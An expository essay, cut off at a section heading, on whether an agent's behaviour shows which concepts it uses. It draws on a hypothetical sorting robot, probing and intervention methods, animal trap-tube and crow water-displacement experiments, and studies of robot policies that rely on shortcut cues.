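# Whether behaviour reveals the concepts a learned agent uses

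## What does it mean to say that a learned agent uses a concept?

A learned agent is a system that acts in an environment and has learned how to act from experience, rather than following rules that someone wrote for it. Examples include a rat in a maze, a robot arm controlled by a neural network, and a program that has taught itself to play a video game. People tend to describe such agents in terms of concepts, saying that the rat knows where the exit is or that the arm recognises cups. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study whether behaviour supports these descriptions, but they often use the same words for different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from several of these fields, allow in *Use and usability* that no single definition of "representation" may suit even all of them.

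### Agents, policies and training

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent has at each moment *t* an internal state zₜ, which sums up what it has observed and done so far. Its policy, written π, maps that state to an action:

aₜ = π(zₜ)

The environment responds with a new observation oₜ₊₁, and the agent updates its state from the old state, the action and the observation:

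zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

An agent's state usually has to hold more than the latest observation, because one camera image of a door may fit several places in a building that each call for a different move. From the outside, a policy is therefore a mapping from what the agent has observed so far, and any goal it has, to its next action. The goal can be given in words. For example, *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements.

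A neural network policy depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts these parameters so that the agent collects more total reward. Engineers often freeze the parameters after training, but the agent's internal state keeps changing from moment to moment. Because reward depends on outcomes, a correct action earns the same amount whatever the agent based its choice on.

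### One behaviour, five rules

Suppose engineers train a robot arm to empty a tray with eight slots in a row. On every training tray, red cubes fill the four left-hand slots and blue balls fill the four right-hand ones. The arm works from left to right and gets a reward for each cube it drops in bin A and each ball it drops in bin B. After training, it sorts a thousand such trays without a mistake.

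A robot that separates red cubes from blue balls on a thousand trays without error shows a behavioural regularity, a stable pattern in what an agent does across situations. At least five rules would produce this result, though an observer would probably say that the robot has learned to tell red cubes from blue balls. The robot could be sorting by colour, by shape, or by both together. It could be sorting by position, putting anything from the left half of the tray in bin A. Or it could be repeating a memorised series of reaches and drops, which wouldn't require its camera.

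Now the engineers put a red ball on the tray. The rules predict the following:

| Rule | Red ball in a right-hand slot | Red ball in a left-hand slot |
|---|---|---|
| Colour: red pieces go in A, the rest in B | A | A |
| Shape: cubes go in A, the rest in B | B | B |
| Combination: red cubes go in A, the rest in B | B | B |
| Position: the left half goes in A, the right half in B | B | A |
| Memorised movements | B | A |

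A red ball in a right-hand slot separates only the colour rule from the other four explanations, so if the ball lands in bin B, all four remain possible. Testing the ball in a left-hand slot as well helps, but the two tests still don't distinguish shape from combination, or position from memorised movements. A blue cube would distinguish shape from combination, since it belongs in A by shape and in B by combination. An empty slot would distinguish position from memorised movements, because an arm that repeats fixed movements will close its gripper on nothing.

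Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More tests reduce it, but only among the explanations that someone has thought of. For example, "Anything that isn't blue goes in A" also fits all the training trays. This rule and the colour rule sort a red ball the same way, so telling them apart requires a green piece.

Both rules give the same results on the training trays, but if someone shuffles the slots, a robot that sorts by colour will still sort perfectly, while one that sorts by position will get about half the pieces wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found a similar dependence in language models. On unfamiliar inputs, the internal features that had driven a model's answers better predicted whether it would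 be right than features chosen without regard to their causal role. Their best method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, which measures how well a predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Researchers have run tests very like the red ball test on real agents. In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went for the gem, as if they had learned "yellow" and ignored "line". Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a smaller maze, where they could train over 1,000 agents. Most of their first hundred agents also chose the gem over the red line, but many agents chose the line when it was green.

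Their explanation is based on the image format. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, and the network receives the red and green values as separate grids of numbers, called channels. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow line are identical. An agent that had learned to find its goal using that channel would head for the green line, and "yellow" would be the wrong word for what it had learned. Few observers would have considered "bright in the green channel" as a candidate rule. The green channel doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, however. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, and a few agents fitted no simple description.

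### Concepts and representations

Whether the robot has the concept "red" depends on what concepts are, and philosophers disagree about this. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, give mental representations, abilities and abstract objects as the main candidates. Philosophers also disagree about whether having a concept is anything more than behaving in a certain way. We can get a working definition without settling these disputes by looking at what concepts do. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, picks out two roles: a concept applies to some things and not to others, and whoever has learned it can do something with it in new cases. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately hard sums that she has never seen before. She may have it only in part, for instance if she can add positive numbers but not negative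 ones.

A concept, then, is a way of grouping situations or things that an agent can apply to new cases and that affects what it does. By that definition, the robot has a concept under four of the five rules, though perhaps not the one the observer had in mind. "Piece in the left half of the tray", for example, counts as a grouping. Under the remaining rule, the arm repeats memorised movements and doesn't group anything.

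A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and is available to the rest of the system. The second condition is needed because things that aren't representations also carry information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without needing a cognitive system.

Baker and colleagues further distinguish whether information is useful for the agent's goals, how usable its format is, and whether it affects what the agent does. For a rat that has to walk through a maze, the texture of the walls is useless unless the rat can also climb out. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them a good deal before a simple readout could recover the object's identity. A state may also carry useful information in a usable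 format without affecting anything the agent does. Information is encoded if a researcher can read it out of the agent's internal states, whether or not the agent acts on it, and used if changing it would change the agent's action in the corresponding way.

Researchers define "representation" differently. Many machine learning researchers apply the word to any activity inside a network that depends on the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve it for components whose function is to encode information about the outside world and so to drive appropriate behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives three criteria: the state bears information, the system uses it, and the state can misrepresent. The third is the least obvious. Suppose that a red reflection on a blue ball activates the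 state that normally accompanies red pieces, and the robot puts the ball in bin A. The robot has made an error if the state stands for red. But if we can say only that the state correlates with whatever activates it, there is no error, because a blue ball under a red reflection is one of the things that activate it.

### Vehicle and content

A representation can be split into its vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state stands for. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the sorting robot, the vehicle might be the activity of a few dozen units in one layer of the network, and the content might be "red".

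*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the study of neural networks, traces much confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for the part of a network that represents something and for the thing represented. A "dog feature" can be a neuron or a dog's snout. An engineer studying the robot has to find out both where the relevant state is in the network and what that state stands for, and she could get the first right and the second wrong. For example, she might find the units that become active for every piece bound for bin A and label them "red". On the training trays, those units would behave the same way if they stood for "cube" or "left half".

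### Probes and interventions

One of the two main tools for studying an agent's internal states is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the situation from those states. To build one for colour, a researcher shows the robot several hundred pieces, records one layer's activity for each, labels each record "red" or "blue", and fits a simple model to predict the label from the activity. If the model also predicts well on pieces not used to fit it, the layer encodes something correlated with colour.

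Whether that something is colour depends on which pieces are used. Freiesleben gives the example of a researcher who looks for the concept "basketball" using images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction the researcher finds in the network may well stand for "orange" instead. The robot's training trays have the same defect, so a probe for colour needs red balls and blue cubes in all of the slots.

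An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see how it affects behaviour. The red ball was an intervention on the input. Baker and colleagues describe studies of the same kind in which frogs reportedly hunt cardboard cut-outs just as they hunt worms, although the cut-outs share only a worm's general shape and movement. This suggests that the frogs' hunting depends on those features alone, but Baker and colleagues add that the inference fails if frogs use some other mechanism when they meet something as unnatural as cardboard.

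Researchers can also intervene on the robot's internal state without changing the scene. While a red cube stays in front of the camera, they overwrite the activity that seems to encode its colour with the activity recorded for a blue piece. If the arm now moves to bin B, that is evidence that the robot uses the colour information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a similar test for language models, in which researchers change a model's internal record of the word "these" from plural to singular and check whether "apple" becomes a more likely next word than "apples". Freiesleben's test for a concept in a network requires both kinds of evidence. Some part of the network must become active with instances of the concept, and removing or altering that part must remove or alter the concept's role in the output.

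### Behaviour, encoding, use and origin

Someone who says that the robot "has the concept red" might mean any of four things. They may mean that the robot behaves a certain way, putting red pieces in bin A on trays of a certain kind, and we can check this just by watching it. They may mean that its internal states encode colour, which we can test with probes. They may mean that the robot acts on the colour it encodes, and we have to intervene to support this. Or they may be making a claim about where the concept came from.

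In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which works from its internal mechanisms. He calls the attempt to understand which concepts a system uses "conceptual interpretability".

People conflate these claims because they are usually true together in familiar cases, but they need not be. A robot that sorts pieces by position may still encode their colour very well, because the camera records colour and the network may carry that information through many layers without it affecting the arm. A probe for colour would succeed on this robot, even though repainting the pieces would not change how it sorts them. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that robot policies encode the object named in a new instruction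 but mostly pick up a different one. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may encode the information in a format the probe cannot read.

A concept's origin is whatever caused the system to have it. Suppose the robot sorts by colour. The cause might be the task, the training trays, an architecture that takes in red, green and blue as separate grids, or the engineers' decision to copy the network from an older robot that already sorted by colour. The sorting doesn't show which of these it was. We can establish that the robot acts on colour without knowing why it does, and a full record of the training would not show which of the five rules the robot learned. Some philosophers do tie content to history, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as an open question for AI whether a state needs the right origin to stand for anything, but the evidence about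 a concept's origin is still different from the evidence about its use.

Sometimes the cause is little more than chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting parameters and the mazes it trained in. One of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way through the maze as competently as a well-trained agent should.

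## What have tests on animals shown about reading concepts from the handling of objects?

An ape that works food past a hole without losing it may know that things fall through holes, or, like the robot that sorts red cubes from blue balls, it may be following some other rule that gives the same results. Since the early 1990s, comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have designed tests to tell such explanations apart. Their best-known test is the trap tube. More than once, they have found that a control didn't show what they thought it did.

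### The trap tube

*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) describes a test on four monkeys that already knew how to push a reward out of a plain tube with a stick. The new tube had a small trap under a hole in the middle of its floor. The food lay to one side of the hole, so pushing from the wrong end dropped it into the trap. Each monkey had 14 blocks of ten trials. Three never did better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, got the food in 95% of trials in the last six blocks.

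Rb might have learned to keep food away from the hole. But because the hole was in the middle, the food was always closer to one end of the tube than to the other, and pushing from the far end always worked. A monkey that had learned only "put the stick in the end farther from the food" would have scored just as well. To separate the two rules, an experimenter has to change the tube:

| Tube | Keep food away from the hole | Push from the far end |
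|---|---|---|
| Trap in the middle | Far end | Far end |
| Trap off-centre, with the food between the trap and the middle | Near end | Far end |
| Trap turned upside down, with no hole in the floor | Either end | Far end |

When the trap was off-centre, the monkey Rb got the food on only 20% of trials, because it kept pushing from the end farther from the food. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that Rb followed a rule based on distance, and that none of the four monkeys took into account what their actions did to the food.

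Chimpanzees did somewhat better. Two research groups tested nine chimpanzees on the tube, and three beat chance. Two of those three also coped with an off-centre trap; one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. But the mistakes came early, so they may have begun with the distance rule and replaced it once it failed.

### The inverted tube

The upside-down trap, which can't catch anything, became a standard control. Reaux and Povinelli reasoned that an animal that understands traps has no reason to avoid it, so an animal that keeps avoiding it must be acting out of habit. They tested Megan, their only chimpanzee to have solved the original problem. She kept avoiding the trap, putting the stick in the far end on 39 of 40 trials, and they concluded that neither she nor the other chimpanzees understood how it worked. Povinelli took this and many similar experiments to show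 that chimpanzees learn about what they can see but know little or nothing about unobservable things such as gravity and force.

In 2005 three psychologists at the University of Redlands in California tried the same problems on adult humans. They gave ten undergraduates a stick and a set of opaque tubes with an M&M inside. When a tube had a working trap and could be solved, the students got the sweet out in all 50 trials. When the traps were upside down and the sweet was closer to one end, they put the stick in the far end on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. When the sweet was exactly in the middle, they chose each end ten times. The students evidently preferred the shorter push. Another 24 students, working from diagrams, chose the far end 88 times out of 96 when the traps didn't work and the sweet was off-centre.

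Megan may not have understood holes, but her 39 trials can't establish that, because the students, who did understand holes, behaved almost the same way.

The Redlands team found a similar problem with the trap table, on which an animal chooses between two rakes, each with food in front of it. In the original version, one rake would drag its food into a hole. In the control, the hole is out of the food's path and both rakes work. The team showed 19 students diagrams of two control tables. On one, 15 students picked the side without a hole, and on the other, 16 did. Most said this made losing the food less likely. Understanding what holes do gave them a reason to avoid even a harmless one. Povinelli's chimpanzees had shown no significant preference on these tables.

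The same team also tested domestic cats. One cat chose the safe side of the trap table on almost every trial after the first ten, then chose both sides equally often once the hole no longer mattered. The team thought it more likely that the standards researchers had applied to chimpanzees were wrong than that this cat understood physics better than most apes, as those standards implied.

### Weighing a control

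We can put a number on what was wrong with the inverted tube. Suppose there are only two possibilities: either a chimpanzee understands holes or it follows the distance rule. The standard way to update the odds between them is:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | understands holes) / P(result | distance rule)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable each hypothesis made the result that the researchers actually got.

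In an invented example, a chimpanzee is equally likely at the start to use the distance rule or to understand holes, and it then pushes from the far end on all ten trials with an inverted tube. If an animal with the distance rule does this 95% of the time, its chance of ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. An animal that understands holes might choose an end at random, in which case its chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The result would then favour the distance rule by about 600 to 1. Reaux and Povinelli read Megan's choices in roughly this way.

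Suppose instead that an animal that understands holes also likes a short push, and uses the far end 95% of the time. The chimpanzee's behaviour then has a probability of 0.6 whether or not it has the concept, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. A hundred more trials wouldn't change them. The chimpanzee did the same thing in both calculations, and only the assumption about what an animal with the concept would do was different. Until 2005, researchers had not checked that assumption on humans, the one species they were sure had the concept.

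The off-centre trap is a much better test. If an animal that understands holes pushes from the correct, near end 90% of the time, and one that follows the distance rule does so 10% of the time, a single correct push favours understanding by 9 to 1, and a single wrong push favours the distance rule by the same ratio. Multiplying these ratios over many trials exaggerates the evidence if the animal is just repeating itself. The ratio also compares only these two hypotheses. A chimpanzee that drops the distance rule after one mistake and learns a new rule will soon behave like one that understands holes, so its first few trials matter most.

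### Rakes, cups and missing tools

Failures on the trap tube were also hard to interpret. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, suspected that apes find it hard to push food away from themselves, so they let ten apes choose between pushing and raking. Nine preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap when it worked and didn't avoid it when it was upside down, which was the pattern researchers had been looking for. The same three failed when they had to push the food.

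The hole works the same way whether the food moves towards the ape or away from it. If these three apes had taken only the pushing test, researchers would have concluded that they didn't understand traps. Results on the trap table also depend on the procedure. Fewer than 10% of chimpanzees solve it within 20 trials when the experimenter has already placed both rakes behind the food, but Girndt, Meier and Call found in 2008 that 74% of their subjects succeeded within ten trials when the animals could choose where to put a single rake.

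An animal that has a concept should also be able to apply it to new cases, and the apes did less well at this. In 2008 Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares gave apes both a trap tube and a trap platform, a flat surface on which the apes had to move food around a hole. About half of the apes did better than chance on each task within 36 trials, but an ape that did well on one was no more likely to do well on the other.

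Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, ran further tests on eight apes that had solved the tube. They built a fake trap that looked exactly like the real one but had no hole connecting it to the tube. Four of the apes no longer avoided it reliably, although two of those four still avoided it on two-thirds of trials, just short of statistical significance. The other four kept avoiding it. They ignored a black rectangle painted in the same place, so they weren't simply avoiding a dark patch. As Martin-Ordas and Call acknowledge, the fake trap has the same weakness as the inverted tube, because an ape loses nothing by avoiding it. All eight apes had been right on their first trial with the real trap, but only three were right when it came back at the end, which is hard to explain if they were watching only for the hole.

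The second experiment required no tool. An experimenter hid food under one of two upturned cups, then dragged each cup across a different gap in a platform. One gap was covered with clear plastic and the other was open. Food under the cup that crossed the open gap would have fallen through, so the food had to be under the other cup. Of 31 apes, 22 chose correctly on their first trial. When opaque covers hid both gaps, only 11 did. When the experimenter exposed a hole only after moving the cups, the apes did no better than chance, which suggests they weren't just avoiding cups near holes. This is some of the best evidence that apes know what holes do, because they had no chance to learn a rule during the test and never had to move the food themselves.

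Even so, if the apes had used a single concept for every task, their individual scores should have correlated across all of them, and they didn't. Apes that did well with the cups tended to do well on the trap table (a correlation of 0.49), and those that did well on the table tended to do well on the tube (0.42), but scores on the platform didn't correlate with scores on any other task. Martin-Ordas and Call suggest that differences in the tasks' movements and layouts may have weakened the correlations. They also point out that an ape could understand each task without noticing that the tasks are alike. Such an ape would lack analogy rather than causal understanding, and we can't tell from a failed transfer test which of the two is missing.

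Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, gave chimpanzees a version of the trap problem that did not require a stick. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. In a second experiment, with 15 chimpanzees, tool use and previous experience of the problem both affected performance. Much of what had looked like ignorance of holes therefore seems to have been difficulty in using a tool while also thinking about something else.

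An animal that learns to avoid one trap in up to 100 trials may have learned only a visual cue. But one of the eight chimpanzees went on to solve two further tasks that shared no visual cue with the first, which is stronger evidence that it used a concept. If each of eight guessing animals had a 5% chance of passing any one test, there would be a 34% chance that at least one passed a single test, but only about a 2% chance that at least one passed two. Seed and colleagues had found a similar pattern in rooks in 2006. Seven solved a tube with two traps, but only one of them did well when the appearance of the traps changed. These results are decent evidence about two individuals but poor evidence about chimpanzees or rooks in general.

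### Crows and floating food

By then many researchers wanted a different test, and they adapted one from Aesop's fable about a thirsty crow that raises the water in a pitcher by dropping in stones. In the laboratory version, food floats out of reach in a tube half full of water, and the bird can raise it by dropping in stones. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery first tried this on rooks in 2009. Most of the later work has used New Caledonian crows, which make stick tools in the wild but don't drop stones into water there.

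In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) found that none of their crows dropped stones without help. The experimenters put stones on a ledge where a crow reaching for the food would knock them in by accident, and the crows soon began dropping them in on purpose. When offered large and small stones, they chose large ones for 88% of their first 20 drops. On the first trial, two crows each picked up a small stone and threw it aside before they had seen what small stones do.

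Taylor and colleagues tested whether the crows had just learned very quickly that large stones go with food. They hid food in one of two horizontal tubes and put a large stone in front of it, with a small stone in front of the empty tube. Large stones predicted food as reliably as before, but they no longer helped bring it closer. If the crows relied only on association, they should have learned the new rule at least as fast. Over 20 trials, they chose the tube with the large stone 46% of the time, no better than chance.

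In a second control, the crows first chose between dropping stones into water or into sand, and then between hidden food marked by a tube of water and an empty tube marked by sand. They chose correctly 58% of the time in the first task and 56% in the second. One crow strongly preferred water when dropping stones and another strongly preferred sand. So only one of the two comparisons showed the group learning better when the cue had a causal role. The two kinds of task also differ in that a crow has to pick up the stone in one and only look at it in the other.

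Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, gave crows six tests, and the crows passed four. The crows put 76% of their stones into water instead of sand. They chose sinking objects over floating ones 88% of the time, solid objects over hollow ones 89% of the time, and a tube with a high water level over one with a low level 87% of the time. They did not prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, although each object raises the water much more in a narrow tube.

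The crows also failed the U-tube test, in which food floats in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes of different colours. A hidden pipe connects one of the wide tubes to the narrow one, so stones dropped into that wide tube raise the food. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows may have failed because they did understand displacement, and it made no sense to them that one tube seemed to affect its neighbour. But crows with no understanding of displacement could fail too, and crows could pass by learning which colour to choose, so the result is little evidence of whether they understand displacement.

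The tests that the crows had passed had a more serious problem. Before the water tests, crows in these experiments learn to drop stones onto a platform, which collapses and releases food. Stones are solid and heavy, and so are the "correct" objects in the later tests. As with the robot trained only on red cubes and blue balls, the right choice therefore has two possible explanations: a crow could pick those objects because it understands how they displace water, or because they resemble the stones that earned it food.

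Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, offered crows solid and hollow objects of the same weight. The crows dropped solid objects 95% of the time with a water tube, and also 95% of the time with a collapsing platform, where only weight matters and both kinds work equally well. Three of the birds favoured solid objects with the platform before they had any experience of water tubes. Earlier researchers had checked that crows didn't prefer to approach one kind of object, but a crow may be willing to approach a hollow object and still not want to pick it up.

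Logan and colleagues also found results in the crows' favour. When there were too few objects to raise the food in the wide tube, four of six crows learned to prefer the narrow one, and three of those four switched to the wide tube when its water level was higher. A fixed preference for narrow tubes can't explain the switch, though the crows may have been responding to how far the food moved after each drop. One crow, Kitty, solved a version of the U-tube task. But when the experimenters removed the colours and exposed the connecting pipe, she chose at random, which suggests she had been choosing by colour.

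Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, measured crows' object preferences and then reversed them. Five crows could drop any object into an empty tube and get a reward. They chose a sinking object first 29 times out of 30, and a solid rather than hollow one 29 times out of 30. The experimenters then rewarded only floating objects until the crows preferred them, and moved on to the water tube. In the first five trials, 31% of the objects the crows dropped were sinking ones, compared with 71% for crows in two earlier studies. The retrained crows improved, reaching 61% over 30 trials. Children aged five to nine who went through similar training mostly chose sinking objects from the first trial.

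A final experiment tested whether crows would choose objects that had earned them food over objects that work better at raising water. Four crows used sinking objects in a tube that leaked, so the food never rose, and floating objects in a tube that an experimenter visibly topped up with a syringe as the objects went in. Then they got an ordinary tube and both kinds of object. On the first trial they dropped floating objects 49 times and sinking ones three times. The first figure includes some objects that a crow fished out and dropped again, but the preference is still very strong. Miller and colleagues suggest, as a second interpretation, that the crows had a weak grasp of displacement but couldn't stop themselves from using objects that had just earned them food 30 times.

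Object preferences therefore explain much of the crows' early success with solid objects and some of it with sinking ones. They don't explain why crows choose water over sand or adjust to the width of a tube, since the objects are the same in both cases. Crows might still solve those problems by repeating whatever moves the food closer. To test this, Miller and colleagues propose hiding the water level from the birds.

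### Morgan's Canon and the logical problem

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Many psychologists follow this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, and so treat a distance rule or a learned association as the default explanation. In the calculation above, the Canon affects the odds before the test, but it can't replace a test that distinguishes between the hypotheses. It is also unclear how to apply the Canon when the "lower" explanation requires separate learned preferences for large stones, heavy blocks and water, while the "higher" one requires a single idea about displacement.

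The strongest form of this dispute concerns mindreading, the attribution of mental states to others. In competitions over food, for example, a low-ranking chimpanzee tends to leave alone food that a dominant one can see. It may know what the dominant sees, or it may have learned to avoid food with a clear line between it and the dominant's eyes. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that the usual experiments can't distinguish these explanations even in principle, because an animal can't observe another's mind and has to rely on visible cues in either case. This is called the logical problem.

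The philosopher Robert Lurz gave a recipe for producing the rival explanation, which Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, sets out in three steps:

1. Start with the claim that animal A expects animal B to do something because B is in a certain mental state.
2. Find the observable cues from which A must have worked out that B was in that state.
3. Delete the mental state, and suppose that A predicts B's behaviour directly from the cues.

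The rival hypothesis makes the same predictions as the mindreading one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the animal does. Only the starting odds can then decide between them, and sceptics usually say that these favour the rival because it is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* describes how the philosopher Elliott Sober laid out this argument. On the mindreading account, the dominant animal's behaviour gives the subordinate beliefs about that behaviour, these lead to beliefs about the dominant's mind, and those guide what the subordinate does. The rival account removes the beliefs about the mind and keeps the other steps.

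### Two replies

In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015), the philosopher of science Marta Halina argues that the logical problem could be raised against any scientific claim about something unobservable, by keeping the observable evidence and deleting the thing it was evidence for. Philosophers call this the theoretician's dilemma, and scientists in other fields carry on without a solution to it. Psychologists can still vary the cues. Over many experiments, chimpanzees have treated a competitor as unable to see food when it faced away, when its eyes were closed and when an opaque barrier stood in between. If these situations have nothing visible in common, the best explanation is that the chimpanzees are responding to whether the competitor can see.

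In a second paper, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have come out differently had the hypothesis been false. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Halina calls such a test severe. Suppose a runner is weighed before and after a marathon on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more, and it reads 50 kilograms both times. This is good evidence that she didn't lose more than five kilograms, since the scale would have shown a loss that large. The reading fits the claim that she didn't lose more than half a kilogram just as well, but it isn't good evidence for that claim, because she could have lost slightly more than half a kilogram without changing the reading.

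Halina argues that, by this standard, mindreading experiments are severe tests of the mindreading hypothesis, because it would count against the hypothesis if chimpanzees treated seeing and unseeing competitors alike. They aren't severe tests of the sceptics' rival hypothesis, because sceptics accept either outcome as compatible with it. She doesn't use likelihood ratios, but we can restate part of her point with them. Suppose the mindreading hypothesis gives a positive result a 90% chance, and a rival compatible with either outcome gives it 50%. Each positive result then favours mindreading by 1.8 to 1, and five in a row favour it by about 19 to 1. A sceptic can avoid this by giving the positive result a 90% chance too, but has to do so before the experiment and accept a negative result as evidence against the rival.

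This reply works well against rival explanations that someone makes up after seeing the data, but less well against a definite rival, such as the claim that chimpanzees track lines of gaze. If chimpanzees did this without reading minds, most of the experiments would probably have come out the same way, and the sceptic can say that the experiments are like the scale that couldn't detect half a kilogram. Halina accepts that a rival can weaken the evidence if it has independent support. There was such support for the distance rule, because Rb pushed food into the off-centre trap, and for the crows' preference for solid objects, because they showed it on a platform where solidity made no difference.

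Cameron Buckner thinks better experiments can't settle the dispute alone, because the two sides haven't agreed on what it takes to represent something. We recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell, so a horse in a good enough cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool us. It would be perverse to conclude that we have no concept of a cow and only a concept of cowish looks, moos and smells. Yet applying Lurz's recipe to cows leads to that conclusion. The example illustrates what philosophers call the problem of distal content, which is to explain how a state can stand for a thing in the world when it responds most reliably to nearby signs of that thing.

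Lurz proposed an experiment to which his own recipe would not apply. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant takes yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones, and separately learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. It then sees a real banana behind such a screen. If it goes for the banana, Lurz argued, it must realise that the dominant sees the banana as orange. Buckner shows that the recipe still applies. The subordinate may have learned to group "yellow thing behind a red screen" with "orange thing in the open" as situations that lead to the same behaviour, which requires no idea of how things look to others.

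Buckner, adapting an idea of the philosopher Fred Dretske, proposes looking at how an animal's cues change as it learns. Suppose that a chimpanzee keeps picking up new signs that another animal can see something, drops signs that turn out to be misleading, and uses what it has learned in unfamiliar situations. If what unites those signs is that they indicate seeing, it is reasonable to say that the chimpanzee represents seeing. It doesn't have to learn every possible sign or avoid every mistake. Whether this is the right criterion for having a concept is a philosophical question, but experimenters can test whether an animal meets it.

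An experimenter could run the same test for holes by teaching an ape that an unfamiliar marking means a gap in the floor, then checking whether it uses the marking on tubes, tables and platforms alike. The chimpanzee that solved two tasks with no visual cue in common with the first comes closest to this, but the lack of correlations with the platform task suggests that most apes would find it hard.

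Some researchers remain sceptical. Vonk (2020) accepts that many species draw inferences from observable connections, but maintains that chimpanzees seem unable to infer unobservable causal forces. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks*, argue that further versions of such tasks will never settle whether chimpanzees think about causes in a more abstract way. They are right if the rival explanation can be revised after every experiment, since no new task can then count against it. But the off-centre trap was also a variant of an earlier task, and it could test the distance rule because the rule made a definite prediction that differed from what a monkey that understood holes would do.

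## How can an AI system succeed at a task without the concept the task seems to require?

The monkey Rb got food out of the trap tube by pushing from the end farther from the food, which worked because the hole was always in the middle. AI systems can succeed for the same kind of reason. If a second cue accompanies the intended one in every training example, a system that follows the second cue does just as well as one that follows the intended cue, both in training and on any test that keeps the two cues together.

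### Robots that reach for missing objects

Vision-language-action policies control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Engineers usually train them on recordings of many robots and then fine-tune them on demonstrations of particular tasks. Many researchers compare policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Leading policies complete over 90% of the tasks.

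In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved by amounts too small to see, so they made bigger changes. When they swapped the salad dressing for alphabet soup without changing the instruction, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and tried to grasp it. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish such as "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still went for the salad dressing along nearly the same path.

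An arm that grasps at empty air could be recognising the scene and going to the target's usual spot, or it could be repeating memorised movements. In either case, it isn't finding the target by sight. Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the target could move before the robot failed. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used policies, never succeeded once the target was much more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5, a later policy with more varied training, still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units away, so it seems to have depended less on the target's usual position.

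A policy that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, failed when one instruction combined the two. Zhou and colleagues think it had no understanding of how the steps fit together, but it may have failed because a longer task is harder in other ways.

In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) placed one object, such as a bottle of ketchup, on a table and instructed a real robot arm to put either that object or one that wasn't there in a bin. They tested every pairing of four objects 20 times. When the instruction named an absent object, π0, π0.5 and a third policy from the same family still tended to pick up the object on the table, often in more than 75% of attempts. Vo and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning. If the demonstrations never include a request for an absent object,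 "grasp what is on the table" fits them as well as "grasp what the instruction names".

### A different target in the same scene

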